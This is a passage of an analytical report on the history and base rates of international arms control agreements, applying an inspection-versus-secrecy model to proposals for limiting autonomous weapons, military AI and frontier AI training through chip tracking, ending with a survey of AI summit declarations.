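In 1967 the United States proposed limits on ballistic missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited nationwide defences and allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. As NTI notes, the two governments exchanged documents stating that they had not violated the treaty. But in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk violated it. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build a wider defence.

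NATO countries proposed talks on intermediate-range missiles in late 1979. The talks began in 1980, and the Soviet Union walked out in 1983. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the INF treaty of 1987 had the most detailed and stringent verification of any nuclear arms control agreement up to then. Inspectors watched each side eliminate its missiles, but Russia later tested and produced a prohibited cruise missile.

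**New places for weapons.** Western governments proposed international checks on objects launched into space in 1957, before the first satellite flew. The Outer Space Treaty, which the General Assembly approved in December 1966, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. FAS's *Outer Space Treaty* reports that the United States had supported a 1963 resolution with the same ban, even though it had no provisions for verification, because the United States judged its own tracking systems good enough.

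Malta raised the issue of military use of the seabed in August 1967. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military use, including the fixed systems the United States used to track submarines. The final treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction. According to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, American negotiators argued that countries could check compliance by observation, because an installation able to handle nuclear weapons would be large and hard to hide.

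The convention against using the environment as a weapon took about two and a half years. The superpowers agreed to discuss the subject in July 1974 and submitted identical drafts in August 1975. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* records that the General Assembly approved the text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The convention bans only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. An accompanying understanding defines "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months or about a season. FAS writes that techniques for modifying the environment played no major role in military planning.

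Sweden and six other countries proposed a ban on incendiary weapons in 1974, in the same paper that covered cluster munitions. Protocol III of the CCW, which states adopted in 1980, only restricts where armies may use them, and Russia has since used them in Syria. The Soviet Union proposed a combined ban on chemical and biological weapons in 1969, but states did not complete the chemical treaty until 1992. By 2022 countries had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks under international verification, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty.

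Two other attempts have not produced an agreed text. In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The talks stalled partly because some states also wanted to ban attacks on nuclear power stations. In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on placing weapons of any kind in space. Russia and China submitted a new draft in 2008, which the United States opposed.

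In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, which scatter debris in orbit. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all countries to make the same promise. Russia and China voted against it.

### Rates and durations

In the next table, an agreement counts as in force if it ever took legal effect. The leading military powers are the European great powers before 1914, the main naval powers between the wars, the two superpowers during the Cold War, and the United States, Russia and China since then. An agreement counts as verified if it entitles other countries or an international body to check compliance, including by satellite. An agreement meets the strict standard in the last column only if the states that accepted its limit have stayed within it ever since, so one that held for thirty years and then collapsed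 fails.

| Attempt (year of text) | Years from proposal | In force | Powers bound | Verified | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectiles from balloons (1899) | Under 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gas shells (1899) | Under 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expanding bullets (1899) | Under 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930) | 8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bombing of civilians (1938) | 15 | No | No | No | No |
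| Nuclear tests, except underground (1963) | 9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction in space (1966) | 9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed (1970) | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons (1971) | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Missile defences (1972) | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environmental modification (1976) | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
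| Incendiary weapons (1980) | 6 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical weapons (1992) | 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | 9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | 34 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cyber operations (2015) | 17 | No | No | No | No |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests (2022) | Under 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
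| Atomic weapons (Baruch Plan) | No text after 80 | No | No | No | – |
| Radiological weapons | No text after 47 | No | No | No | – |
| Any weapons in space | No text after 45 | No | No | No | – |
| Verification of the biological weapons ban | No text after 35 | No | No | No | – |
| Autonomous weapons | No text after 13 | No | No | No | – |

The rates come out close to those for the five main cases, with narrower ranges:

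| Test | Count | Simple rate | Corrected rate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | 18 of 23 | 78% | 76% | 58–90% |
| Binding and in force | 15 of 23 | 65% | 64% | 45–81% |
| Leading military powers bound | 13 of 23 | 57% | 56% | 37–74% |
| Independently verified | 4 of 23 | 17% | 20% | 7–37% |
| Behaviour has kept to it | 8 of 23 | 35% | 36% | 19–55% |

The first two rates are probably too high, because the sample omits some failed proposals. One is a 1978 Soviet draft to ban neutron bombs, and disarmament archives must contain other forgotten drafts. Ten more such failures would cut the rate for binding agreements from 65 to 45 per cent.

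The median time from proposal is nine years if unfinished attempts count as unfinished. Leaving them out would lower it to seven.

States first proposed 15 of these limits before 1979, and 13 of those became binding law. Of the eight proposed since, only the INF treaty and the protocol on blinding lasers did. Part of the contrast is artificial, because historians have had longer to forget the early failures and the newest proposals have had less time to succeed. But the attempts to limit radiological weapons and weapons in space are more than forty years old, so lack of time does not explain their failure. For a proposal made now, the later cases are a better guide than the average over the whole period. With Laplace's correction, they give a rate of 30 per cent for a binding agreement, with a range from about 8 to 60 per cent.

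Long waits for an agreement often ended suddenly, as with biological weapons in 1971. The Soviet Union refused for years to discuss space separately from American missile bases abroad. In September 1963 it dropped that condition, and the General Assembly passed its resolution within a month. In February 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to treat intermediate-range missiles separately from other nuclear issues, and the American and Soviet leaders signed a treaty less than ten months later.

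### Conditions that go with success

Five conditions may help explain which attempts succeed, and an observer can judge all five without seeing secret documents. They overlap with the factors that Scharre and Lamberth, Crootof, and Watts consider important. The table lists the attempts that meet each condition.

| Condition | Attempts that meet it |
|---|---|
| Low military value: armed forces had little use for the weapon, or a ready substitute | Expanding bullets, nuclear tests, weapons of mass destruction in space and on the seabed, biological weapons and their verification, environmental modification, radiological weapons, blinding lasers |
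| Few possessors: at most five states could field it when talks began | Atomic weapons, nuclear tests, weapons of mass destruction in space and on the seabed, missile defences, environmental modification, intermediate-range missiles, any weapons in space, anti-satellite tests |
| Visible compliance: outsiders would notice a serious breach without entering the country | Balloons, gas shells, expanding bullets, submarines, bombing, nuclear tests, weapons of mass destruction in space and on the seabed, missile defences, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, cluster munitions, anti-satellite tests |
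| Visible harm to civilians before the text, or by 2026 if there is none | Submarines, bombing, atomic weapons, nuclear tests, incendiary weapons, chemical weapons, cluster munitions, autonomous weapons |
| No veto: one unwilling government could not stop adoption | Balloons, gas shells, expanding bullets, cluster munitions, anti-satellite tests |

The 1899 conference counts as a forum without a veto because it adopted the ban on expanding bullets over British and American objections. Talks between two governments count as having a veto, since either government can refuse an agreement.

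Each cell in the next table gives the success rate among attempts that meet the condition, followed by the rate among the rest.

| Condition | Adopted | In force | Powers bound | Verified | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value (9 attempts) | 78% / 79% | 78% / 57% | 78% / 43% | 11% / 21% | 67% / 14% |
| Few possessors (9) | 78% / 79% | 67% / 64% | 67% / 50% | 33% / 7% | 56% / 21% |
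| Visible compliance (13) | 100% / 50% | 85% / 40% | 69% / 40% | 15% / 20% | 54% / 10% |
| Visible harm to civilians (8) | 75% / 80% | 63% / 67% | 50% / 60% | 13% / 20% | 25% / 40% |
| No veto (5) | 100% / 72% | 80% / 61% | 40% / 61% | 0% / 22% | 60% / 28% |

Visible compliance is the factor most clearly associated with reaching an agreement. States adopted a text in all 13 attempts where outsiders could see a breach, but in only five of the ten where they could not. If visibility made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But most of the 13 are bans on using a weapon in war, which leaves evidence on the battlefield, while most of the others would have restricted possession or development. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of visibility from the effect of bans on use restricting governments less.

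States were no more likely to adopt a text when the weapon had low military value, but they were much more likely to comply with it. They kept six of nine limits on weapons of low military value and two of 14 limits on other weapons. A gap like this would occur by chance about one time in 60. But the table contains 25 comparisons, so one or two striking gaps could well be due to chance.

This condition is also vulnerable to hindsight, because it is easy to conclude that a weapon had little value after armies have given it up. Forecasts made in advance are a fairer test. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) judged that states were unlikely to accept a meaningful treaty on these weapons in the near future, mainly because they were unsure how effective the weapons would be. Ten years later there is still no treaty. This supports his approach only slightly, because most proposals of recent decades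 have failed to become binding.

Three of the four verified agreements covered weapons that few countries possessed. The exception, the Chemical Weapons Convention, shows that many countries can accept inspections, although it took them 23 years. Agreements are more likely to be adopted in a forum where no country has a veto, but the leading powers stay out more often, as they did with cluster munitions. Cases with visible harm to civilians have slightly lower rates on every test. This doesn't show that suffering hinders agreement, because the weapons armies use heavily are both the most likely to harm civilians and the ones armies least want to lose.

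The form of the limit also matters. Scharre argues, in an extract reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals, that complete bans do better than rules on how armies may use a weapon. Four limits in the sample, on submarines, bombing, incendiary weapons and cyber operations, allow a weapon or method in war but forbid its use against some targets. States broke all four of these and kept eight of the other 14 texts.

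### How much depends on the coding

Several of these scores could reasonably have gone the other way. The table shows three alternatives.

| Change | Effect on the rates |
|---|---|
| Score the comprehensive test ban of 1996 instead of the partial ban of 1963 | In force falls from 65% to 61%; powers bound from 57% to 52% |
| Do not count the resolutions of 1938 and 2022 as adopted texts | Adopted falls from 78% to 70%; kept from 35% to 30% |
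| Accept Scharre and Lamberth's more lenient verdicts on four treaties | Kept rises from 35% to 52% |

The third change makes the biggest difference. Scharre and Lamberth call the bans on biological and chemical weapons generally successful with some exceptions, and say the ABM and INF treaties succeeded during the Cold War. Their standard suits a government deciding whether a treaty would be worth having, since thirty years of restraint has value even if it ends. A government deciding whether to rely on a rival's promise is better served by the stricter standard.

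Not counting the two resolutions also lowers the record for visible compliance from 13 texts in 13 attempts to 11, still well above five in ten. The median duration stays at about nine years under all three changes. Dating the proposal on cluster munitions from 2006 instead of 1974 would lower the median to eight years.

Only the Seabed Treaty passes all five tests, and only if letting parties observe each other's activities counts as verification. The treaty gives them no general right to board or enter installations. If observation does not count, no agreement in the sample passes every test. If a country's ability to watch from a distance is enough, even when the treaty has no clause about it, the Outer Space Treaty and the 1963 test ban also pass. All three treaties left the superpowers free to keep their nuclear missiles on land and in submarines, and to continue testing warheads underground.

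## Why rivals rarely accept limits, and where AI stands

When two rivals build up their arsenals in step, both spend heavily and neither gains much on the other, so both would be better off agreeing not to. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such agreements are uncommon because inspectors could learn more than whether a country is complying. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which a government can address by letting its rival inspect. But if the inspections expose the country's weak points, the rival may do better by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement.

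### How much inspection a deal needs

Their model has two states, A and B, which dispute something both want, such as territory. B can try to build a new weapon, and A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either offers B a share of what they dispute or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to try to build the weapon. B reveals a successful attempt at once, because it gains by showing its new strength, but a failed attempt stays secret unless A detects it.

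Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A makes better offers in return. Suppose A has no inspectors and relies on its own spies and satellites. The deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
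- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- S is what the two states together gain from the deal, compared with what they would get if it collapsed.
- k is the cost of an attempt.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the weapon.
- V is what B would get if the deal collapsed before it had the weapon.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus S for complying, and B loses it if the attempt succeeds or if A detects a failed attempt.

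If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 1, k = 0.1 and W − V = 3, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3, or 0.44. The risk is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.18 + 0.72τ. The deal therefore needs a detection chance τ of at least 0.26/0.72, or about 36 per cent. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the illustration | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
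| The deal is worth twice as much (S = 2) | 6% |
| The weapon brings a larger gain (W − V = 5) | 86% |
| An attempt succeeds more often (λ = 0.3) | 70% |
| An attempt succeeds twice as often (λ = 0.4) | Even 100% is too low |

In the last row, detection no longer deters B, because B is so likely to have the weapon before A can respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short enough for A to react before B gets far. That assumption suits battleships, which took years to build, better than it suits software.

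If its own intelligence is too weak, A needs B's cooperation. B can raise τ by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or handing over records. But the visitors may also count B's other weapons, find targets or recruit spies. A deal with inspections must still deter secret cheating, and it must also satisfy a security condition:

1 + δC − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here C is what A could expect from a conflict that began while B was open to inspection. The right-hand side is the combined value of lasting peace to the two states, which is 10 when δ = 0.9. The left-hand side is what A could get by exploiting the inspections plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If that sum exceeds 10, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

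Continuing the illustration, suppose W is 5, V is 2, and conflict is worth 7 to A before any inspections. The deal then survives only if inspections raise the value of conflict to A to no more than about 7.5. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter B from arming, but not so much that A would rather fight. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, the rivals arm. If inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always work, however strong the temptation to arm.

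Coe and Vaynman reach similar results in an online appendix when both states can arm. They also show that, without a deal, B keeps inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Refusing inspections is therefore poor evidence that a government is hiding a banned weapon.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

The United States misread Iraq in this way. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing international inspectors, almost always at places connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces. The office that had concealed the weapons also ran his security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. He had good reason to fear this, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him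 and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Some scholars doubt that any inspections could have proved that Iraq had no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the American-led search after the invasion did so at modest cost. But an occupying army has access that no independent government would grant, so the search does not show that a workable level of inspection existed before the war. The search does support their claim that Saddam could not safely have allowed that much access.

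Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships but never their armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, and the British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production and conscription gave a country trained men it could quickly call up. Britain refused inspections because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

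The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but limited them in SALT I in 1972. By then, each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without visiting them. The missiles covered by the INF treaty were smaller and mobile, so satellites were not enough. The United States at first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections at far fewer places.

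Inspectors also needed a way to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that identified the missile by measuring neutrons from its warheads, with little disruption to the site.

These cases fit the theory well, and it could explain why states adopted a text in every attempt where outsiders could see a breach. The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures their size, not the share of failures that the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and judged how severe each trade-off was from what officials said. Officials can cite secrecy to avoid a deal they dislike for other reasons. In the Soviet case, political leaders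 came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The theory also suggests that agreement would be easier with better sensors, which reduce the need for visits, and between open societies, which are easier to watch from outside. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying could also help, but both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret, and Iraq had reason not to trust its inspectors to do that.

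### Civilian uses

Many military technologies have civilian versions, which makes inspection both more necessary and more dangerous. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe separate two properties that people often combine under the term "dual use": how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors will learn about much more than the agreement covers.

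| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s |

Nuclear technology shows why the distinction helps. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders have to inspect it to tell which it is doing. Governments allow this because the inspection reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. With warships, an inspector in a shipyard could learn a great deal, but outsiders can recognise a battleship without going inside.

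Cyber weapons and satellites have both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and an inspector sent to check its purpose might learn how a country gathers intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. The ban on biological weapons is a partial exception, but states agreed to it only by leaving out inspections.

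A technology's position can change. In the 1960s, American and Soviet missiles stood on much the same launch pads as civilian space rockets. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets remained above ground. This change is a second possible explanation for SALT I, alongside better satellites. The two are hard to separate because both changes happened within a few years.

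### Value, horror and practicality

Governments must also want a limit before inspections matter. Lamberth and Scharre therefore divide the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. Whether a limit is desirable depends on the weapon's military value and on how horrible it seems, whether because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or could set off a war. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet of the two, the major powers have agreed to a worldwide ban only on chemical weapons. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to the governments that own them.

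Feasibility has four parts: a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, states' ability to comply, their ability to verify one another's compliance, and a small number of countries that must agree. Lamberth and Scharre argue that fear of retaliation restrains armies. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

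These criteria are broader than the inspection model but less exact. They do not define how horrific a weapon must be to outweigh its military value, so two people could apply them to the same weapon and reach different forecasts. They are most useful as a list of separate questions to ask about each proposed limit.

### Three different things to limit

The term "AI arms control" covers at least three kinds of proposal. Some would restrict autonomous weapons, others would restrict military AI in general, including software for intelligence, planning and command, and others would limit the training of the most capable models, whoever trains them. The table rates each kind against the conditions. The ratings are judgements, and some could change within a few years.

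| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Military AI in general | Training the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Partly; experts agreed on a description in 2026 | No | Yes, if the limit is an amount of compute |
| Low military value | No; armies already use some | No | No, though the value is indirect |
| Visible breach | Sometimes, when armies use them | Rarely | Yes at large sites, no at small ones |
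| Few secrets at risk | No; inspectors would see weapon software | No | Partly; counting chips reveals less than checking their work |
| Few countries needed | No | No | Yes for now |

Autonomous weapons are hard to inspect because they can look exactly like ordinary ones. An inspector may be able to see a weapon's sensors but not its software, and even if inspectors read the code, an army could change it with an update after they leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider equipment that would monitor the software continuously and report changes, but they warn that a routine improvement on the eve of a conflict could then look like a breach of the agreement and frighten the other side.

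Their more practical suggestion is to limit things that other states can observe. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties did something similar by banning whole classes of missile instead of checking which carried nuclear warheads. A drone ban would make breaches visible, but armies would also have to give up the human-piloted drones they now use in large numbers. States could also agree on how autonomous ships behave near other vessels. Other states could see a breach, though a software update could change the ships' behavior without warning.

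Military AI in general is a weaker candidate for limits. There is no agreed definition of what it covers, and Lamberth and Scharre compare a complete ban to a nineteenth-century treaty against industrialisation. Most uses leave no outward trace. For example, a rival could not tell whether a general who ordered an attack was following a computer's advice. Governments could still agree to limit particular uses, but for many of those uses each would have to take the other's word that it was complying.

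Fujimoto and Benz add three contrasts with nuclear weapons, taken from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built nuclear weapons, which require large physical plants and changed over decades. Private companies lead in AI, which is digital and may change substantially during a single negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that no instrument detects dangerous behavior in an AI system the way a neutron detector detects nuclear material, and that methods for reading a model's internal workings do not yet give results all experts would accept.

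Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI belongs in the dead zone. Checking a large model might require access to its algorithms and training data, which are valuable to competitors as well as enemies. For this reason, they reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. AI could also push other weapons into the dead zone. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it may look more like a merchant ship.

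One proposal is for the leading countries and companies to form a "cartel" that keeps military systems recognisable, for example by running them on distinct hardware or building in identifying marks. The argument is that the leaders would gain because visible forces deter better and keep later limits possible. The missile precedent supports only part of this. The superpowers put their missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and easier arms control was a side effect. Governments have less reason to make a weapon recognisable when disguise would help it survive.

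### Counting chips

The strongest argument against this pessimism is that companies train large models on specialised chips in data centres, and chips are physical objects that can be counted. A limit on computing power also does not require agreement on what intelligence is or which algorithm is dangerous.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for checking such a limit. They divide the work into three tasks:

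- **Monitor known chips.** Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch each data centre, instruments would measure its power use and network traffic, and checkers would rerun some of the declared work to confirm what it was.
- **Track new chips.** Officials would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and states would halt production at any factory where tracking was impossible.
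- **Find hidden chips.** Governments would use satellites, records of sales and electricity use, spies and whistleblowers.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies supply high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A factory for leading chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

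Vaynman and Volpe disagree that the supply of AI has such choke points, and cite the competitive models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built despite American export controls. Chip production is highly concentrated, but a developer with fewer or older chips can still make progress by using them better. DeepSeek's success is therefore stronger evidence that chip limits can't be relied on to stop AI than that chips can't be counted.

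Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the company that owns them, but a sales record naming the owner does not show which building holds the chips. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could find more.

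Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If all the world's chips were H100s, such a site would need only one in 2,000 of them. Smaller data centres are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten find that searching for hidden sites is the first task to fail as the limit falls, and two of the eight proposals include no method for doing so.

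In the inspection model, very large data centres resemble battleships because rivals can see them from a distance and they take time to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, which is far slower than a software update but much faster than building a battleship. Satellites could therefore support a limit on the number and size of such sites without inspectors, but they could not reveal whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

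### What chip checks leave unsolved

Checking what chips are doing raises the conflict between transparency and security again. Koopmanschap and Barten judge the monitoring technically sufficient because, if all else fails, inspectors can cut the power. They do not consider legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. These objections are central because a government whose companies or armed forces depend on a data centre would probably refuse to let a rival switch it off.

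Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that would confirm what a developer trained without revealing the model or the data. A reliable version would let inspectors check one fact while learning little else, as the neutron detector did for the INF missiles. Some existing chips lack the security features that many of these schemes need. Measurements taken outside the chip might fill the gap, but it is still uncertain whether they can cover every case.

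Better algorithms create a different difficulty, because they let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a task that needs 10,000 chips now would need 625 in three years and about 40 in six. A satellite that can find the 10,000-chip site would miss the two smaller ones. The rate for today's leading models may be quite different, but any steady improvement eventually makes the site too small for inspectors to find.

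Negotiators could lower the limit as methods improve. Each reduction would add smaller companies and universities to the sites to watch, and hidden sites would be harder to find. Strict tracking of new chips would help by keeping the hidden stock from growing, but the chips already hidden could still do more as algorithms improved.

Finke notes that a cap on compute also does not stop AI from advancing, because developers can keep improving their methods and data while staying under it. An agreement could restrict research too, but research needs fewer chips than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a violator might develop forbidden methods in a small secret data centre, then use them for a large training run in a monitored one. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the large run, but not if the violator also trained the model in secret.

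Limits on training do little to control models that already exist. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, although the company had tried to restrict access. An agreement would need to protect trained models as well as count chips, and inspectors cannot confirm that every copy of a file has been destroyed.

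These problems make a strict, lasting limit on capability much harder than a temporary limit on the largest training runs. A temporary limit could work even if some chips were unaccounted for, as long as a violator could not secretly gather enough of them for a prohibited run. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With a gap that small, each government would worry about even brief undetected cheating.

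### Whether AI belongs in this reference class

Many proposals for AI governance borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that companies develop much of it, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. The comparison between chips and uranium is also imperfect because chips give off no radiation. Nuclear technology has no equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy.

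Hatz defends the analogy on other grounds, arguing that it gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, warns them about past mistakes and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. None of these benefits requires the technologies to be alike. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but taking a base rate from it does require some likeness. Hatz also cites a reply that is more relevant to base rates, from the researcher Mauricio Baker. Baker argues that checks on chips could reduce AI's verification problems to a level that nuclear negotiators have handled before, though this depends on unfinished technical work.

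Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap is a "category error". They regard AI as a general capability, like industry, and argue that computing time, trained models and engineers cannot be inspected or capped. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the category argument, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

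Their argument is persuasive for military AI in general but not for chips. They recommend that the United States and its allies deny chips and chipmaking tools to China, which would require much of the same tracking as an agreement. Their evidence of smuggling is a stronger objection to an agreement on chips. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly disguised the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Two governments that both wanted a limit would have more reason to stop this trade than China has now, but neither could be sure how hard the other was trying.

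Autonomous weapons and military AI as a whole need different reference classes. Autonomous weapons are weapons in the ordinary sense, and talks on limiting them are already one of the 23 attempts in the wider sample. Limiting military AI as a whole is too broad a goal to count as an attempt, although a ban on a particular use could qualify. Similarly, states in the industrial age limited submarines and poison gas without trying to limit engines or chemistry.

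A limit on training the most capable models fits the sample least well, because it would restrict a civilian industry to prevent dangers that are partly military. The closest precedent in the sample is the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which failed. Outside the sample, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 put civilian nuclear plants under inspection in most of the world. But it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas a limit on AI training would have to bind the leading powers. With so few comparable cases, a forecast for such a limit should have a wider range than the sample's rates suggest and depend more on whether checks on chips work.

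## Agreements on AI so far

Between February 2023 and November 2026, governments adopted more than a dozen international texts on AI outside the talks on autonomous weapons. Most took less than a year to complete. Only one is a treaty, and it does not cover national defence. None of them caps the capability of an AI model or gives one country the right to inspect another's systems.

### The AI summits

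In June 2023 Britain announced that it would host a summit on the safety of advanced AI. At the summit on 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promises cooperation on research, but it doesn't oblige any government to do anything.

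Later hosts kept the format but widened the subject to innovation, jobs and access for poorer countries. China did not join the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and had too little on national security. A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a declaration based on voluntary cooperation.

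The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models at about the same time. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and many did. These results are useful, but the only restraints are on companies that volunteered, and no government gave up a capability.

### Declarations on military AI

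The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of meetings on military AI, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a general call to action that about 60 countries supported. At the same meeting, the United States published its own political declaration, which it revised with other governments and relaunched that November. Countries that endorse the declaration promise, for example, to review the legality of military AI, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly.

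| Text | Date | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| US declaration on military AI | November 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
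| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 countries | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

The two leading AI powers have both joined only three of these eight texts, and those three commit their signatories to very little. One explanation is that the two powers drop out as the commitments become more specific. Another is that the American government changed. Both American refusals came after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Biden administration had endorsed similar texts. Both explanations could be true, since the Trump administration did sign in New Delhi. An American endorsement of a voluntary text seems to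 last only as long as the administration that gives it.

The effect of the military declarations is hard to see. The American one largely repeats rules the Pentagon had already set for itself, so the United States gave up nothing by proposing it. Outsiders also can't tell whether another country's army has trained its officers properly or tested an off switch.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

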